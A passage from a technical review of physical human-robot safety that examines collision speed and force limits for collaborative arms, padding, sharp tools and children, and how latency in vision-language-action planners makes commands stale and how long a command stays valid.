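The UR10e bounced back after most collisions, so usually only the limit for brief contact mattered. With its least restrictive safety settings, the robot stayed within that limit at 0.3 m/s in one position but exceeded it at 0.2 m/s in another. With a padded touch sensor connected to the emergency stop, it could move at 0.45 to 0.5 m/s, about a twofold gain relative to the limit for brief contact. Svarny and colleagues describe this as almost four times the prescribed speed because they compare it with 0.13 m/s.

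The KUKA iiwa stayed in contact and kept pressing, so the sustained limit mattered too. At 0.2 m/s, the lowest speed tested, it exceeded that limit in two of three positions without padding. The formula permits 0.16 m/s.

The formula's speed limits were lower than necessary for free collisions. Svarny and colleagues had the robots hit a 5.3 kg sliding block, for which the formula would limit the UR10e to about 0.52 m/s. The two lighter robots stayed within 280 N at speeds up to 0.7 m/s, as did a 255 kg industrial arm at up to 0.6 m/s.

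The motors probably explain part of the difference between free and clamped collisions. Svarny and colleagues used the measured forces to estimate the mass that would have produced them. In some slow clamped collisions the UR10e behaved like a 60 kg object, although its calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. A motor that keeps pushing during the impact would have this effect, but less so in a free collision, which ends sooner.

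Padding absorbs part of the collision energy, so Svarny and colleagues add the energy stored in the pad to the formula. With a pad that can compress by 16 mm, the example arm's allowed speed for a clamped hand doubles from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. In tests, padding without an active sensor reduced the peak force by 40 per cent or more in free collisions. In clamped collisions, the average reduction was 32 per cent on the KUKA iiwa with its strictest stop, but only 6 per cent on the UR10e with its least restrictive settings.

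Thumm and colleagues had better results with clamped contact. They limited the energy of a Schunk arm and used a force sensor to stop it after contact. In tests with four tool shapes and five simulated body parts, no measured force exceeded its limit. They tested only one arm, with a low effective mass of 4.3 kg, so the result may not carry over to heavier arms.

### Choosing the masses and the type of contact

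Engineers can apply the same specification to the same collision and get very different limits. Kirschner and colleagues trace this to its definitions, which sometimes distinguish contacts by whether the person can move away and sometimes by how long the force lasts. A robot that pins a hand for a fifth of a second and then springs back fits neither category properly. For the example arm, the possible combinations give a tenfold range:

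| Assumption about the hand | Force limit | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Free to move | 140 N | 0.67 m/s |
| Clamped | 280 N | 0.26 m/s |
| Clamped | 140 N | 0.13 m/s |

The 0.67 m/s result is especially misleading because its strict force limit makes it look cautious, even though it assumes that the hand can move away. For a clamped hand, the formula gives 714 N at that speed, about five times the limit. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for combining that limit with that assumption, and recommend treating the body part's mass as infinite whenever clamping is possible.

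Even for a free hand, the effective mass depends on how stiffly the person holds the arm. The 0.6 kg figure covers the hand alone, but Thumm and colleagues give 5.6 kg for the whole arm. If the whole arm moves with the hand, the permitted speed falls from 1.35 to 0.51 m/s.

The robot's effective mass also varies with its pose and the direction of impact. A more exact estimate for direction u is

1/m = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

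Here M describes how the robot's mass is distributed over its joints, and J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. Zanella and colleagues compared this estimate with the specification's constant value across the workspace of a simulated Franka arm. The constant value was usually too high and reduced the permitted speed to between 56 and 90 per cent of the average, depending on the body part. In some poses it was too low, which would let the robot move too fast.

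Other cautious assumptions reduce the permitted speed much more. When Zanella and colleagues also assumed that every contact might be clamped, it fell to 27 per cent of the average for the chest and 14 per cent for the hand. If the robot must also treat every contact as a blow to the face, the speed falls to 5 to 7 per cent for most body parts. These proportions are more useful than the absolute speeds, some of which would produce forces above the limits. For a free hand and the constant mass, the analysis gives about 2.0 m/s, but the 280 N limit allows only 1.4 m/s.

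Zanella and colleagues expect the more exact mass to improve both speed and safety. But in tests by Kirschner and colleagues, the same kind of estimate raised the Franka's calculated speed and resulted in a force of 413 N instead of 280 N. A lower mass estimate therefore justifies a higher speed only if measurements confirm the resulting force.

Distinguishing free contact from clamped contact has a clearer benefit. Thumm and colleagues treat clamping as impossible if the gap between the robot and the nearest surface is wider than the body part, or if the robot is moving away from that surface. They replayed recordings of six people doing manual tasks and simulated a robot arm working beside them. An arm that never exceeded 0.25 m/s completed 39 per cent of the motion it would have made without restrictions. An arm using their method completed 93 per cent, or 82 per cent when it treated every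 contact as clamped.

The method needs a model of the surrounding surfaces and the positions of the person's body parts, which the team obtained from a motion-tracking system. With this information, the example arm would need to slow to 0.13 m/s only where it could trap a hand, for example while lowering a tool to the bench, rather than being limited as if clamping were possible throughout its motion. Elsewhere the limit would usually be 0.54 m/s, based on contact with the chest.

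### Sharp tools

The force limits apply to blunt contact. A small contact area concentrates the force, and Zanella and colleagues calculate that halving the area halves the permitted speed when pressure is the limiting factor. *Safe physical HRI* assumes a contact area of at least 1 cm² and calculates a speed limit of 0.42 m/s for a blow to the chest. Under the force limit alone, the same robot could move at 0.58 m/s.

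Pain thresholds are hard to apply to edges and points because a sharp object can break the skin at a low force. Researchers have therefore measured skin damage directly. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes tests in which pendulums struck pig feet, which resemble human hands, with edged and pointed objects. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) covers clamped hands, and *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) adds thresholds for shearing contact.

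Thumm and colleagues use such experiments to set a limit of 0.02 J for an edge against a clamped hand, compared with 0.49 J for a blunt surface. The example arm would have to slow to 0.05 m/s to stay below 0.02 J. At the 0.13 m/s that the standard formula permits, it carries more than six times that energy. If the hand is free, the limit for an edge rises to 0.375 J because the hand can move away before the edge cuts deeply.

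Held objects are a particular problem for robots with AI planners, because the planner may choose which object to pick up. An arm with a smooth gripper poses a different hazard when it holds a screwdriver. The speed limit has to suit the sharpest object within reach, unless a reliable check identifies what the gripper is holding.

### Children

The volunteers in these studies were adults. Han and colleagues tested only men aged 19 to 32, and Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. The formula can give a misleading answer for a child. Halving the mass of the hand raises the example arm's permitted speed from 1.35 to 1.89 m/s, but this assumes that a child's hand can tolerate the same 280 N.

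A robot's working height also matters because it affects which part of the body the robot might hit. Kim and colleagues found that the energy of their cable-soldering robots was within the limits for hands, arms and torsos. They considered contact with the head unlikely because the tools work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor. That is reasonable in a factory, but a young child's head can be at that height. A robot that may meet children has no tested contact speed to rely on, so it should stop before it reaches them.

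### Gripping and pressing

When a robot grips or presses on purpose, it moves slowly and its motors supply most of the force, so the limit has to apply to the force itself. Commands that contain only positions can still produce large forces. If a target lies 10 mm below the surface of the bench, a stiff controller pushes harder and harder to reach it, and a hand between the robot and the bench takes the full force.

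Slow pressing gives the controller time to react. In the spring model, the force on a clamped hand reaches 140 N after the tool has pressed 1.9 mm into it. With a force sensor and a reaction time of 0.1 s, the example arm can stop before that point if it approaches at less than about 19 mm/s.

The robot's own settings can cap the force. Svarny and colleagues list two of the UR10e's safety presets, which limit the force at the tool to 120 N and 250 N. Only the 120 N preset is below the sustained limit for a hand, which is 140 N. A task that needs more than 140 N requires some other protection, such as a guard that keeps hands out of the gap.

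Grippers often need much less force. To hold a 2 kg object between two gripper fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each has to press with about 20 N. A cap of 40 N would leave a reasonable margin for movement and keep the force well below 140 N if the gripper closed on someone's finger. Narrow or sharp gripper fingertips could still injure someone at 40 N.

These caps do not make long or repeated contact safe. Zanella and colleagues point out that guiding a robot by hand, or carrying a load with it, can strain muscles and joints even when each force is acceptable. They find that current standards barely address this, so engineers have no established limit for how long or how often a robot may press on someone.

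At the contact speed of 0.13 m/s, the example arm also takes 7.6 s to complete a chunk planned to last one second, so it executes the last steps long after the planner issued them.

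## How commands become stale and what happens when they are executed

Even at full speed, the example arm executes the last steps of a chunk about a second after the camera took the image used to plan them. By then the arm has moved, and people and objects may have moved too.

### Adding up the age of a command

The delay outside the model varies from robot to robot. Black and colleagues timed the stages of a request on two real robots, with the model on a workstation in the same building:

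| Stage | Mobile robot | Fixed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Network | 21 ms | 7 ms |
| Resizing images | 11 ms | 1 ms |
| Other | 10 ms | 3 ms |
| Total | 139 ms | 109 ms |

The mobile robot's small computer needed 11 ms just to shrink the images. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of about 170 ms for a two-armed robot: 99 ms for the model, 40 ms for the local network, and 30 ms for processing data and writing logs to disk.

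Neither total includes the camera's own delay or the time from command to motion. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* puts the first at about 51 ms and the second at about 15 ms. For the example arm, these add to the 273 ms for the network and the model. Each step in a chunk also waits for the steps before it to run.

| Contribution | First step executed | Last step, elapsed steps dropped | Last step, none dropped |
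|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to robot's computer | 51 ms | 51 ms | 51 ms |
| Network and model | 273 ms | 273 ms | 273 ms |
| Waiting inside the chunk | 0 ms | 707 ms | 980 ms |
| Command to motion | 15 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Total | 339 ms | 1,046 ms | 1,319 ms |

An arm that drops elapsed steps skips the 13 steps whose time passed while it waited for the chunk, and executes the last of the 50 steps 980 ms (49 × 20 ms) after it sent the image. An arm that plays the whole chunk from the start executes the last step 273 ms later, about 1.25 s after it sent the image. These figures leave out delays from the camera and motors, as studies of delay usually do.

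The figures in the table apply when the server is free. If the server takes 97 ms per answer and another robot's request is ahead in the queue, the arm may wait up to 97 ms longer.

At 1.6 m/s, a person walks 0.44 m during the 273 ms latency alone. The person standing 1.2 m from the example arm could reach it in 0.75 s, when the arm would still be executing a chunk of commands planned from an image that shows them at a distance.

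*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) converts latencies for the VLA π0 into whole control steps at 50 steps a second. The last column, added here, shows how far a person walks in that time.

| Where the model runs | Latency | Delay in steps | Person's travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| B100 data-centre processor, no network | 3.2 ms | 0 | 0.5 cm |
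| RTX 4090 consumer processor, no network | 31.1 ms | 1 | 5 cm |
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 | 8 cm |
| B100 nearby, Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 | 1 cm |
| B100 nearby, 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 | 4 cm |
| B100 nearby, 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 | 12 cm |
| B100 in a fast cloud, wired | 23.4 ms | 1 | 4 cm |
| B100 in a slow cloud, 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 | 44 cm |

These latencies are the calculated best cases from *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, and real systems can be much slower. Agouzoul timed SmolVLA, a far smaller model than π0, on an older consumer graphics card. The model took 405 ms per chunk, a delay of 20 steps.

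Answers can arrive frequently and still be stale. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang and colleagues calculate that the slow-cloud connection delivers 3.7 answers a second if the robot waits for each one. If the robot sends images without waiting, it gets about 50 answers a second, but each is still based on an image 273 ms old.

One command can also depend on inputs of different ages. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), the part of the model that produces motions has a delay of 50 ms, while a slower vision-language part supplies context from earlier images. *Leap-VLA* (2026) logs the age of such context for every request in its tests. A time stamp taken only from the newest image would understate the age of the command's older inputs.

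### How long the arm moves without new information

The age of a command also depends on how often the robot requests a new chunk. *VLALagBench* compares synchronous operation with two asynchronous schedules. A "lazy" robot requests the next chunk as late as it can without running out of steps, and a "continuous" one sends a new request as soon as the last answer arrives. If the robot executes H steps per chunk and the latency is L steps, the average age in steps is

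(H − 1)/2 + L for the synchronous and lazy schedules

(3L − 1)/2 for the continuous schedule

For the example arm, L is 13. The last column below gives the longest time between a change in the scene and the first motion that takes it into account.

| Schedule | Steps executed per chunk | Average age | Longest time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 50 | 0.75 s | 1.52 s |
| Lazy | 37 | 0.62 s | 1.00 s |
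| Continuous | 13 | 0.38 s | 0.52 s |

The worst case is again a change just after the camera takes an image. On the lazy schedule, the arm takes its next image 37 steps later, then waits another 13 steps for the answer. The continuous schedule halves the response time but needs almost three times as many requests.

### Steps whose time has passed

*DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robot should drop steps planned for moments that have already passed, because the scene has since changed.

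The arm has moved too, by 27 cm for the example arm at full speed. If its commands are positions, the first step of the new chunk is about 27 cm behind the arm, and reaching it in 20 ms would require more than 13 m/s. If its commands are relative movements, the arm covers that distance again and overshoots.

*FutureRTC* includes results for SmolVLA with and without this correction. The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

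| Delay in steps | Success, elapsed steps dropped | Success, chunk played from its first step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.3% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 8.4% |
| 15 | 61.3% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 56.2% | 0.7% |

Dropping steps corrects the timing, but *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) points out that the robot then executes later predictions from the same old image. In *Leap-VLA*, for example, each step lasts 50 ms, and the robot takes an image four steps before it needs the next chunk. It discards the first four steps of that chunk and executes the next ten, starting the first when the image is 0.2 s old and the last when it is 0.65 s old.

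Counting elapsed steps gets harder when the robot does not move at the planned speed. In *Same Path, Less Time*, Chen (2026) ran an existing robot speed-up method asynchronously, and successes fell from 45 to 20 out of 50. The arm covered less of the path than the software assumed, so each new chunk of commands began at the wrong point. Successes rose to 47 with commands that added up the planned movements exactly.

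The same mistake can happen when a safety function slows the arm, because the number of steps completed no longer matches the time elapsed. At half speed, the example arm completes about seven of the 13 steps planned for the 273 ms wait. If it then drops all 13 because their time has passed, it skips six steps it hasn't made, or about 12 cm of the path, and may cut a corner that the planner meant it to go around. If it drops only the seven it has completed, it stays on the path but reaches a moving object later than planned.

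### Aiming at where things were

*VLALagBench* measures the effect of latency on tasks with moving targets. In one simulated task, a robot must set a bowl down within 3 cm of the centre of a moving plate. With the plate moving at 0.1 m/s, a synchronous robot succeeded in 71.5 per cent of runs without latency and in 40.5 per cent with 100 ms of latency. Picking up a moving bowl requires less precision, and success fell only from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent.

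Latency makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. *VLALagBench* estimates the equivalent target speed as

v × (1 + a(s − s₀)/s₀ + b·I/H)

Here v is the real speed, s is the average age of the commands, s₀ is their average age without latency, and I is the number of steps per chunk during which the robot stands still. The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. For the plate task with the VLA π0.5, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32, so 100 ms of latency makes a plate moving at 0.10 m/s about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.15 m/s. Across four tasks, the predicted success rates were typically off by 5.7 percentage points.

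Asynchronous operation recovers some of the loss. In a task where the robot drops an object into a moving basket, the lazy schedule raised success from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent at 200 ms of latency, largely because the arm no longer paused and fell behind. At 50 ms, the continuous schedule also helped with the plate. At 200 ms, neither schedule reliably restored success on the tasks that need precision. The targets moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, one eighth of a person's walking speed.

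### Jumps between chunks and bursts of old commands

Even when the timing is right, a new chunk may not continue the old one smoothly. Averaging the two can be worse, because if one path goes over an obstacle and the other goes under it, their average can run into the obstacle.

In tests by Black and colleagues, this kind of averaging caused oscillations that triggered a protective stop. The same arms ran when no latency was added, so the late commands caused this physical failure.

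A network stall can cause a different failure. Suppose a server sends each step to the example arm separately, over a connection that delivers every message in order, such as WebSocket, which Black and colleagues used. After a two-second stall, 100 old steps arrive almost at once. If the controller tries to execute them immediately, it commands up to 2 m of motion in an instant, which triggers the speed limit.

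If the controller queues the steps and executes them at the normal rate, the motion stays within the speed limit. But every step is two seconds late, and new steps are also late until the controller clears the queue. Black and colleagues' software avoids this backlog by replacing the current chunk whenever a new one arrives. The robot can still execute a single late chunk unless it also checks the chunk's age.

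### Four remedies compared

Agouzoul compared four methods that help a VLA cope with delay. The baseline, called "naive", switches to each new chunk when it arrives.

Real-time chunking, developed by Black and colleagues, treats the steps that the arm will execute while it waits for a new chunk as fixed. The model then generates the rest of the new chunk to continue from those steps, much as image software fills a gap in a photograph. The remaining steps of the old chunk also influence the new one, with a weight that falls to zero. The extra computation raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms. A later version trains the model to continue from fixed steps, so it adds no computing time in operation.

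*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. If the robot is in state s₁ and will make the movements a₁ and a₂ while it waits, its future state is s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂. The model receives this state with the current image. Tang, Sun and colleagues found that VLAs tend to make little use of the robot's state, so they also retrain the model on examples that pair one image with several future states.

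A2C2 keeps the old chunk and adds a small network that runs at every control step, using the newest image to correct the next movement. One correction took about 7 ms in Agouzoul's measurements, which fits within a 20 ms step. A2C2 is the only one of the four that uses new images while a chunk is playing.

Agouzoul tested the methods in two simulators. One was Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator with fast tasks, where Agouzoul ran ten of its tasks 2,048 times at each setting with a very small model. With chunks of 16 steps and a delay of eight, the naive method solved fewer than 40 per cent of the tasks and A2C2 solved more than 90 per cent. With chunks of 30 steps and delays of up to 15, A2C2 still did best, but the original real-time chunking was barely better than the naive method at long delays.

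The second test used 40 LIBERO tasks, ten attempts at each, and SmolVLA with chunks of 50 steps. The approximate success rates were:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking learned in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained for delays of up to 8 or 16 steps | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

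In the LIBERO test, the robot played each chunk from its first step, without dropping elapsed steps, which probably explains much of the naive method's collapse. In *FutureRTC*, the same type of model still succeeded in 56.2 per cent of attempts at this delay when it dropped the elapsed steps, although the training and the number of steps executed per chunk differed. VLASH also had an unrealistic advantage in the LIBERO test, because it received the robot's true future states from recorded data. Agouzoul treats VLASH's result as an upper limit.

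The choice of method therefore depends on the delay. On LIBERO, real-time chunking performed best with little or no delay, and A2C2 performed best at delays of four steps or more. VLASH has to be trained for the expected delay. On Kinetix, training it for delays of up to 15 steps instead of four improved its results at long delays but lowered its score by almost ten percentage points at short ones.

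Unlike Agouzoul, Black and colleagues used physical robots. They gave two-armed robots six tasks, including lighting a candle and making a bed. With real-time chunking, the robots worked as fast with 200 ms of added latency as without it, while robots that waited for each chunk slowed steadily as latency increased.

### Results from later in 2026

With newer methods, the success rate falls less as the delay grows. *FlashVLA* (Li, Tang and Liu, 2026) has the model work on several successive chunks at once, each at a different stage of completion, so that later chunks continue earlier ones. On LIBERO, a robot that waited for each chunk succeeded in 96.9 per cent of attempts. FlashVLA succeeded in 97.8 per cent with a delay of one step and stayed above the waiting robot's rate at delays of up to four steps. At four steps, VLASH fell to 93.1 per cent.

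*FutureRTC* predicts both where the robot will be and what the camera will see when the new chunk starts. At a delay of 20 steps, this raised SmolVLA's success rate on LIBERO from 56.2 to 69.4 per cent. The method also had the highest success rates in three tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 20 attempts per task and latencies of about 170 and 320 ms.

*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* reports success rates 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points higher than with synchronous operation across four model sizes. Its simulator keeps running while the model computes, so the simulated world can change before the model's answer arrives, as the real world can.

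### Why higher success does not make old commands safe

Most of these methods predict the robot's own motion from the commands it already has and will execute during the wait. The robot has no such commands from which to predict how a person will move. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the future surroundings remain unknown, and *EagleVLA* (2026) adds that predicting only the robot's state helps less as latency grows.

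Predicting the camera image does not solve this problem either. *FutureRTC* calculates the new image from the old one and the robot's planned motion, assuming that the robot causes most of the visible change. That is a good assumption for LIBERO, where objects stay still until the robot moves them. But if a person steps towards the arm just after the camera takes the old image, the predicted image will not show that step.

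A safety limit has to cover the worst case. In 0.98 s, a person can walk 1.57 m in any direction, which is more than the 1.2 m between the person and the example arm. The person could therefore already be within reach when the last step runs, however well the model interprets the old image. A2C2 receives new images, so it could in principle respond to that person, but it is a learned correction and nobody has shown how often it would fail.

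The tests record whether the robot completed its task and how quickly or smoothly it did so, but not how hard it hit something or how close it came to a person. A dropped bowl and a collision both count simply as failed attempts. Agouzoul also kept the delay fixed within each test, whereas real delays vary. The software of Black and colleagues uses the longest of the last ten delays as its estimate, so an unusually long delay can still exceed it.

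The remedies reduce jumps, which makes a robot less likely to trip its protective stop but also removes a sign that its commands are stale. In tests by Black and colleagues, robots using real-time chunking worked just as well with images 200 ms older, although a person can walk another 0.32 m in that time. Good performance therefore cannot show that commands are recent enough, so commands need an expiry time that the robot checks against a clock.

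## Choosing how long a command stays valid

The freshness window is the maximum age of a usable command. Engineers can base it on the hazard, by calculating how old an image can be before an arm acting on it could no longer stop short of a person. They can also base it on the system's latency, by adding a margin to the time a command normally takes to arrive. For the example arm at full speed, the hazard-based window is only 0.12 s, but the first step of a chunk is already 0.34 s old when it moves the motors.

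### Starting from the hazard

Suppose the planner's image shows a person at distance D, and the arm needs a distance S to stop. The difference is spare distance. As the command ages, the person may walk towards the arm at speed h while the arm moves towards the person at speed v, so the window is

W = (D − S) / (h + v)

These figures leave out position uncertainty and the reach allowance. At 1.0 m/s, the example arm needs 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 m to stop, which leaves 0.31 m to spare when the person is 1.2 m away. The person and the arm approach each other at 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6 m/s, so a command stays valid for 0.31/2.6 = 0.12 s. The controller therefore rejects a command that took 273 ms to arrive.

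At 0.25 m/s the arm needs only 0.31 m to stop, which leaves 0.89 m to spare. The gap closes at 1.85 m/s, the window grows to 0.48 s, and the same command passes. Other distances and speeds give these windows:

| Distance to the person in the image | Window at 1.0 m/s | Window at 0.5 m/s | Window at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | none | 0.15 s | 0.26 s |
| 1.2 m | 0.12 s | 0.34 s | 0.48 s |
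| 2.0 m | 0.43 s | 0.72 s | 0.91 s |
| 3.0 m | 0.81 s | 1.20 s | 1.45 s |

Slowing the arm allows a longer window only up to a limit, because the person keeps walking. At 1.2 m, the window cannot exceed 0.65 s even if the arm barely moves.

With the camera and motor delays included, the first step is 339 ms old and is valid only at speeds up to 0.50 m/s. A controller that counted only the 273 ms would wrongly allow speeds up to 0.64 m/s.

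Each later step is 20 ms older than the one before. At 0.25 m/s, only seven of the 37 steps left in a newly arrived chunk take effect within the window, so the controller has to check the age of every step, not just that of the chunk on arrival. Those seven steps last 0.14 s, but if the arm waits for each answer before it sends the next image, it gets a new chunk only every 0.27 s, so it keeps stopping. To move continuously, it would have to send images more often.

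The position uncertainty and reach allowance calculated earlier add 0.31 m to the stopping distance. This shortens the window at 1.2 m to zero at full speed and to 0.31 s at quarter speed, which is too short even for the first step. At this distance, the planner's images cannot be relied on to protect the person.

A validity window based on the hazard does not depend on how quickly the planner answers. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) applies this to a simulated mobile robot whose language model may take most of a minute to interpret a sign or a delivery request. Meanwhile, the robot follows its old plan. It calculates the last moment it could start braking without coming too close to a wall or a pedestrian, testing times from 0 to 10 s in steps of 0.2 s. If no new plan has passed the same check by that moment, the robot's clock triggers the brakes.

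Worst-case assumptions would make these deadlines very short, because a pedestrian could walk to any point in the corridor in less than a minute. Iqbal instead predicts each pedestrian's path and draws a disc around each predicted position, with larger discs for later times. The discs are sized to cover a chosen proportion of the prediction errors found in simulated scenes. The protection is therefore statistical and assumes that pedestrians behave like those in the simulation.

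When the model answered immediately, it made wrong decisions in 25 per cent of the missions with corridor signs, compared with 1 per cent when it completed its reasoning first. Following the old plan until the deadline, rather than braking as soon as the model started working, reduced late arrivals by up to 64 per cent. In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit a wall or a person while it was moving.

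An expiry window can stop a robot in time, but the robot may still be standing in someone's way. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, and they walked into the stopped robot in 23 per cent of the main missions. The figure was 32 per cent in live tests, in which a real onboard computer controlled the simulated robot.

### Starting from the system's latency

Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, derive the window from latency. Their server directs a four-legged robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. One model describes the camera image and another proposes an action. A separate program then calculates where each robot could be over the next 1.5 s and rejects motions that might lead to a collision. Their rule for the window is

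window ≥ total latency + margin

The team budgeted 750 ms for the image model, 300 ms for the language model, 100 ms for the collision check and about 50 ms for everything else, for a total of 1.2 s. These are design estimates, not measurements. Commands stayed valid for 1.5 s when the path was clear and 2.0 s when a person was moving through the scene.

The rule keeps the robots running, because a window shorter than the latency would reject every command. But it doesn't account for how close people are or how fast they move, so a command that is still valid may be unsafe. If the server took twice as long, the rule would roughly double the window, even though acting on older images is more dangerous.

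A moving person is a reason to shorten the window, but Dwedar and colleagues chose the longer value, 2.0 s, because a scene with a moving person varies more. A person can walk 3.2 m in that time, and the people their system detected were only 0.91 m away on average. The window is also half a second longer than the period the collision check covers.

The robots average only 0.09 m/s, which reduces the danger. Dwedar and colleagues list no expired commands among the rejections from 65 seconds of operation, so the tests do not show whether the windows were well chosen. Even the longer window might sometimes stop the robots unnecessarily, because the upper estimates for the separate stages add up to 2.04 s.

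Engineers need both calculations because the hazard sets the longest acceptable window and the latency sets the shortest workable one. For the example arm at full speed, the window can be at most 0.12 s but must be at least 0.34 s plus a margin, so no window works. Engineers could slow the arm below 0.5 m/s or move it farther from the person.

They could also run the model closer to the robot. Jiang and colleagues calculated a best-case latency of 8.4 ms for a nearby server. At that latency, the first step would be about 74 ms old and would still be valid even at full speed. The arm would still need a new chunk every few steps.

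### Why the window is needed when another sensor watches people

The 0.12 s window applies only if the arm relies on the planner's image for the person's position. If a safety-rated scanner measures the distance and has its own path to the brakes, it protects the person however old the command is. Engineers can then choose a longer window based on the hazards the scanner does not cover.

A scanner that detects people may not register that someone has moved a cup, turned a part or put a tool on the bench. The arm could then knock over the cup or close its gripper on the wrong object. For these hazards, the spare distance is the error the task can tolerate, and the closing speed is the speed of the object.

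*Alpha* (2026) gives an example in which old information did no harm. A robot reached for a block using an observation half a second old, and the block had since settled 2.5 cm lower. The gripper could tolerate an error of about 3.5 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 15 attempts. If the block had been moving at 0.1 m/s, it would have travelled 5 cm in that time and the gripper would probably have missed. The window for that speed is 0.035/0.1 = 0.35 s. The example arm's first step would just fall within this window, but its second would not.

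The window also matters when the arm may touch people. A chunk takes 7.6 s at the contact speed of 0.13 m/s, and in that time someone may put a hand between the tool and the bench. The force limit restricts how hard the arm presses, but without an expiry time the arm would keep pushing toward a target set before the hand was there.

An engineer may calculate several validity windows for one command, such as one for a moving target and one for a hand on the bench. The controller should apply the shortest.

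### Estimating the window from recent changes

Worst-case speeds can make a window much shorter than it usually needs to be. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, use recently measured changes instead. They study software in which a language model approves or rejects each action before the system carries it out. Their Freshness-Bounded Shield estimates how many steps an approval will last:

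window = min(longest permitted window, m / max(u, ε))

Here m is the distance between a monitored quantity and its limit, and u is the average recent change per step. The small constant ε keeps the window finite when nothing is changing. If the quantity has already reached its limit, the window is zero. After each step, the shield updates the average:

new u = 0.1 × latest change + 0.9 × old u

This is the same calculation as dividing spare distance by closing speed, except that u measures how fast the quantity has been changing rather than how fast it could change.

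Shraga and colleagues tested the shield in five software simulators, none of which involved a robot. They counted how many approved actions were no longer acceptable eight steps later:

| Simulated system | Expired approvals without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Cloud computing workloads | 24.7% | 0% |
| Self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
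| Switching between object detectors | 6.8% | 0% |
| Assigning jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The approvals in this test came from a fixed rule that was correct at the time of checking, so the results show only the effect of delay, not the mistakes a real language model would add.

A shield could avoid expired approvals by rejecting every action, so its effect on performance also matters. Shraga and colleagues measured this effect only in the sensor network. The average score there was −960 both without any check and with the shield, which varies the time limit with conditions. A fixed time limit lowered the score to −1,200.

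The formula is a heuristic, as Shraga and colleagues acknowledge, because a sudden change can be faster than the recent average. Suppose it is applied to the distance between the example arm and the person, measured 50 times a second. The person walks up to 1.2 m at 1.6 m/s while the arm waits, then stands still for one second. The average change falls from 32 mm to 0.16 mm per step, and with 0.31 m to spare, the formula gives a window of about 38 s unless the cap is lower. But the person could start walking again at any moment, so the worst-case window is still 0.12 s. The method is therefore better suited to deciding when a task needs a newer plan than to protecting people.

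### Becoming more cautious as information ages

With a fixed window, a command has full effect until it expires and none afterwards. A controller can instead keep a greater distance from an object as its last identification of that object gets older:

r = r₁ + p (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ is the distance to keep from an ordinary object, r₂ is the distance to keep from a person, and p is the estimated chance that the object is a person. After the camera system identifies an object as a box, p starts near 0 and rises until a new image confirms that it is a box.

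Suppose the example arm stays 0.1 m from a box and 0.9 m from a person, and p rises towards 1 with a time constant of 0.5 s. The arm would stay 0.44 m away when the identification is 273 ms old and 0.79 m away when it is one second old. A fresh identification would let the arm move closer again.

If p rises towards 1 as information ages, old information can only make the arm more cautious. If p settles at 0.5 instead, the distance shrinks with age after the system has identified a person, even though nothing has shown that the person left.

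A robot can also give old advice less weight. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, describe a robot that drives on pavements. A fast planner proposes new paths 5 to 20 times a second, and a vision-language model takes one to three seconds to choose among them. By the time the answer arrives, the proposals have changed, so the robot favours current paths that resemble the chosen one. It multiplies this preference by

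e^(−age/τ)

where τ is typically 3 to 5 s. With τ = 5 s, an answer that is five seconds old keeps 37 per cent of its original weight.

In simulation, the robot succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs with delays of up to 5 s. When it instead kept following the last path the model chose, the success rate fell sharply at delays above 2 s. The combined method can tolerate old answers because they only influence which path is chosen from those the fast planner has just calculated from new observations. It still depends on that planner, a learned model trained to avoid obstacles, to propose safe paths.

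How long a command stays valid also depends on what it specifies. An instruction to stay on the pavement may remain correct for a minute, but a target position for a gripper may be wrong in a fraction of a second. *Leap-VLA* describes a similar difference within a single image: the layout of the scene tends to persist while the positions of the arm and the objects drift. Engineers can therefore let instructions in words stay valid for longer than joint targets, provided that a faster process checks the resulting motion.

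### Time stamps and clock error

To apply a window, the controller needs the time the camera took the image, because a clock that starts later leaves out part of the delay. Dwedar and colleagues describe their time stamp in one place as the time the server computed the command and in another as the time of the scene it used. If the clock starts when the command is ready, a command at the 2.0 s limit depends on an image about 3.2 s old. Shraga and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting from the observation.

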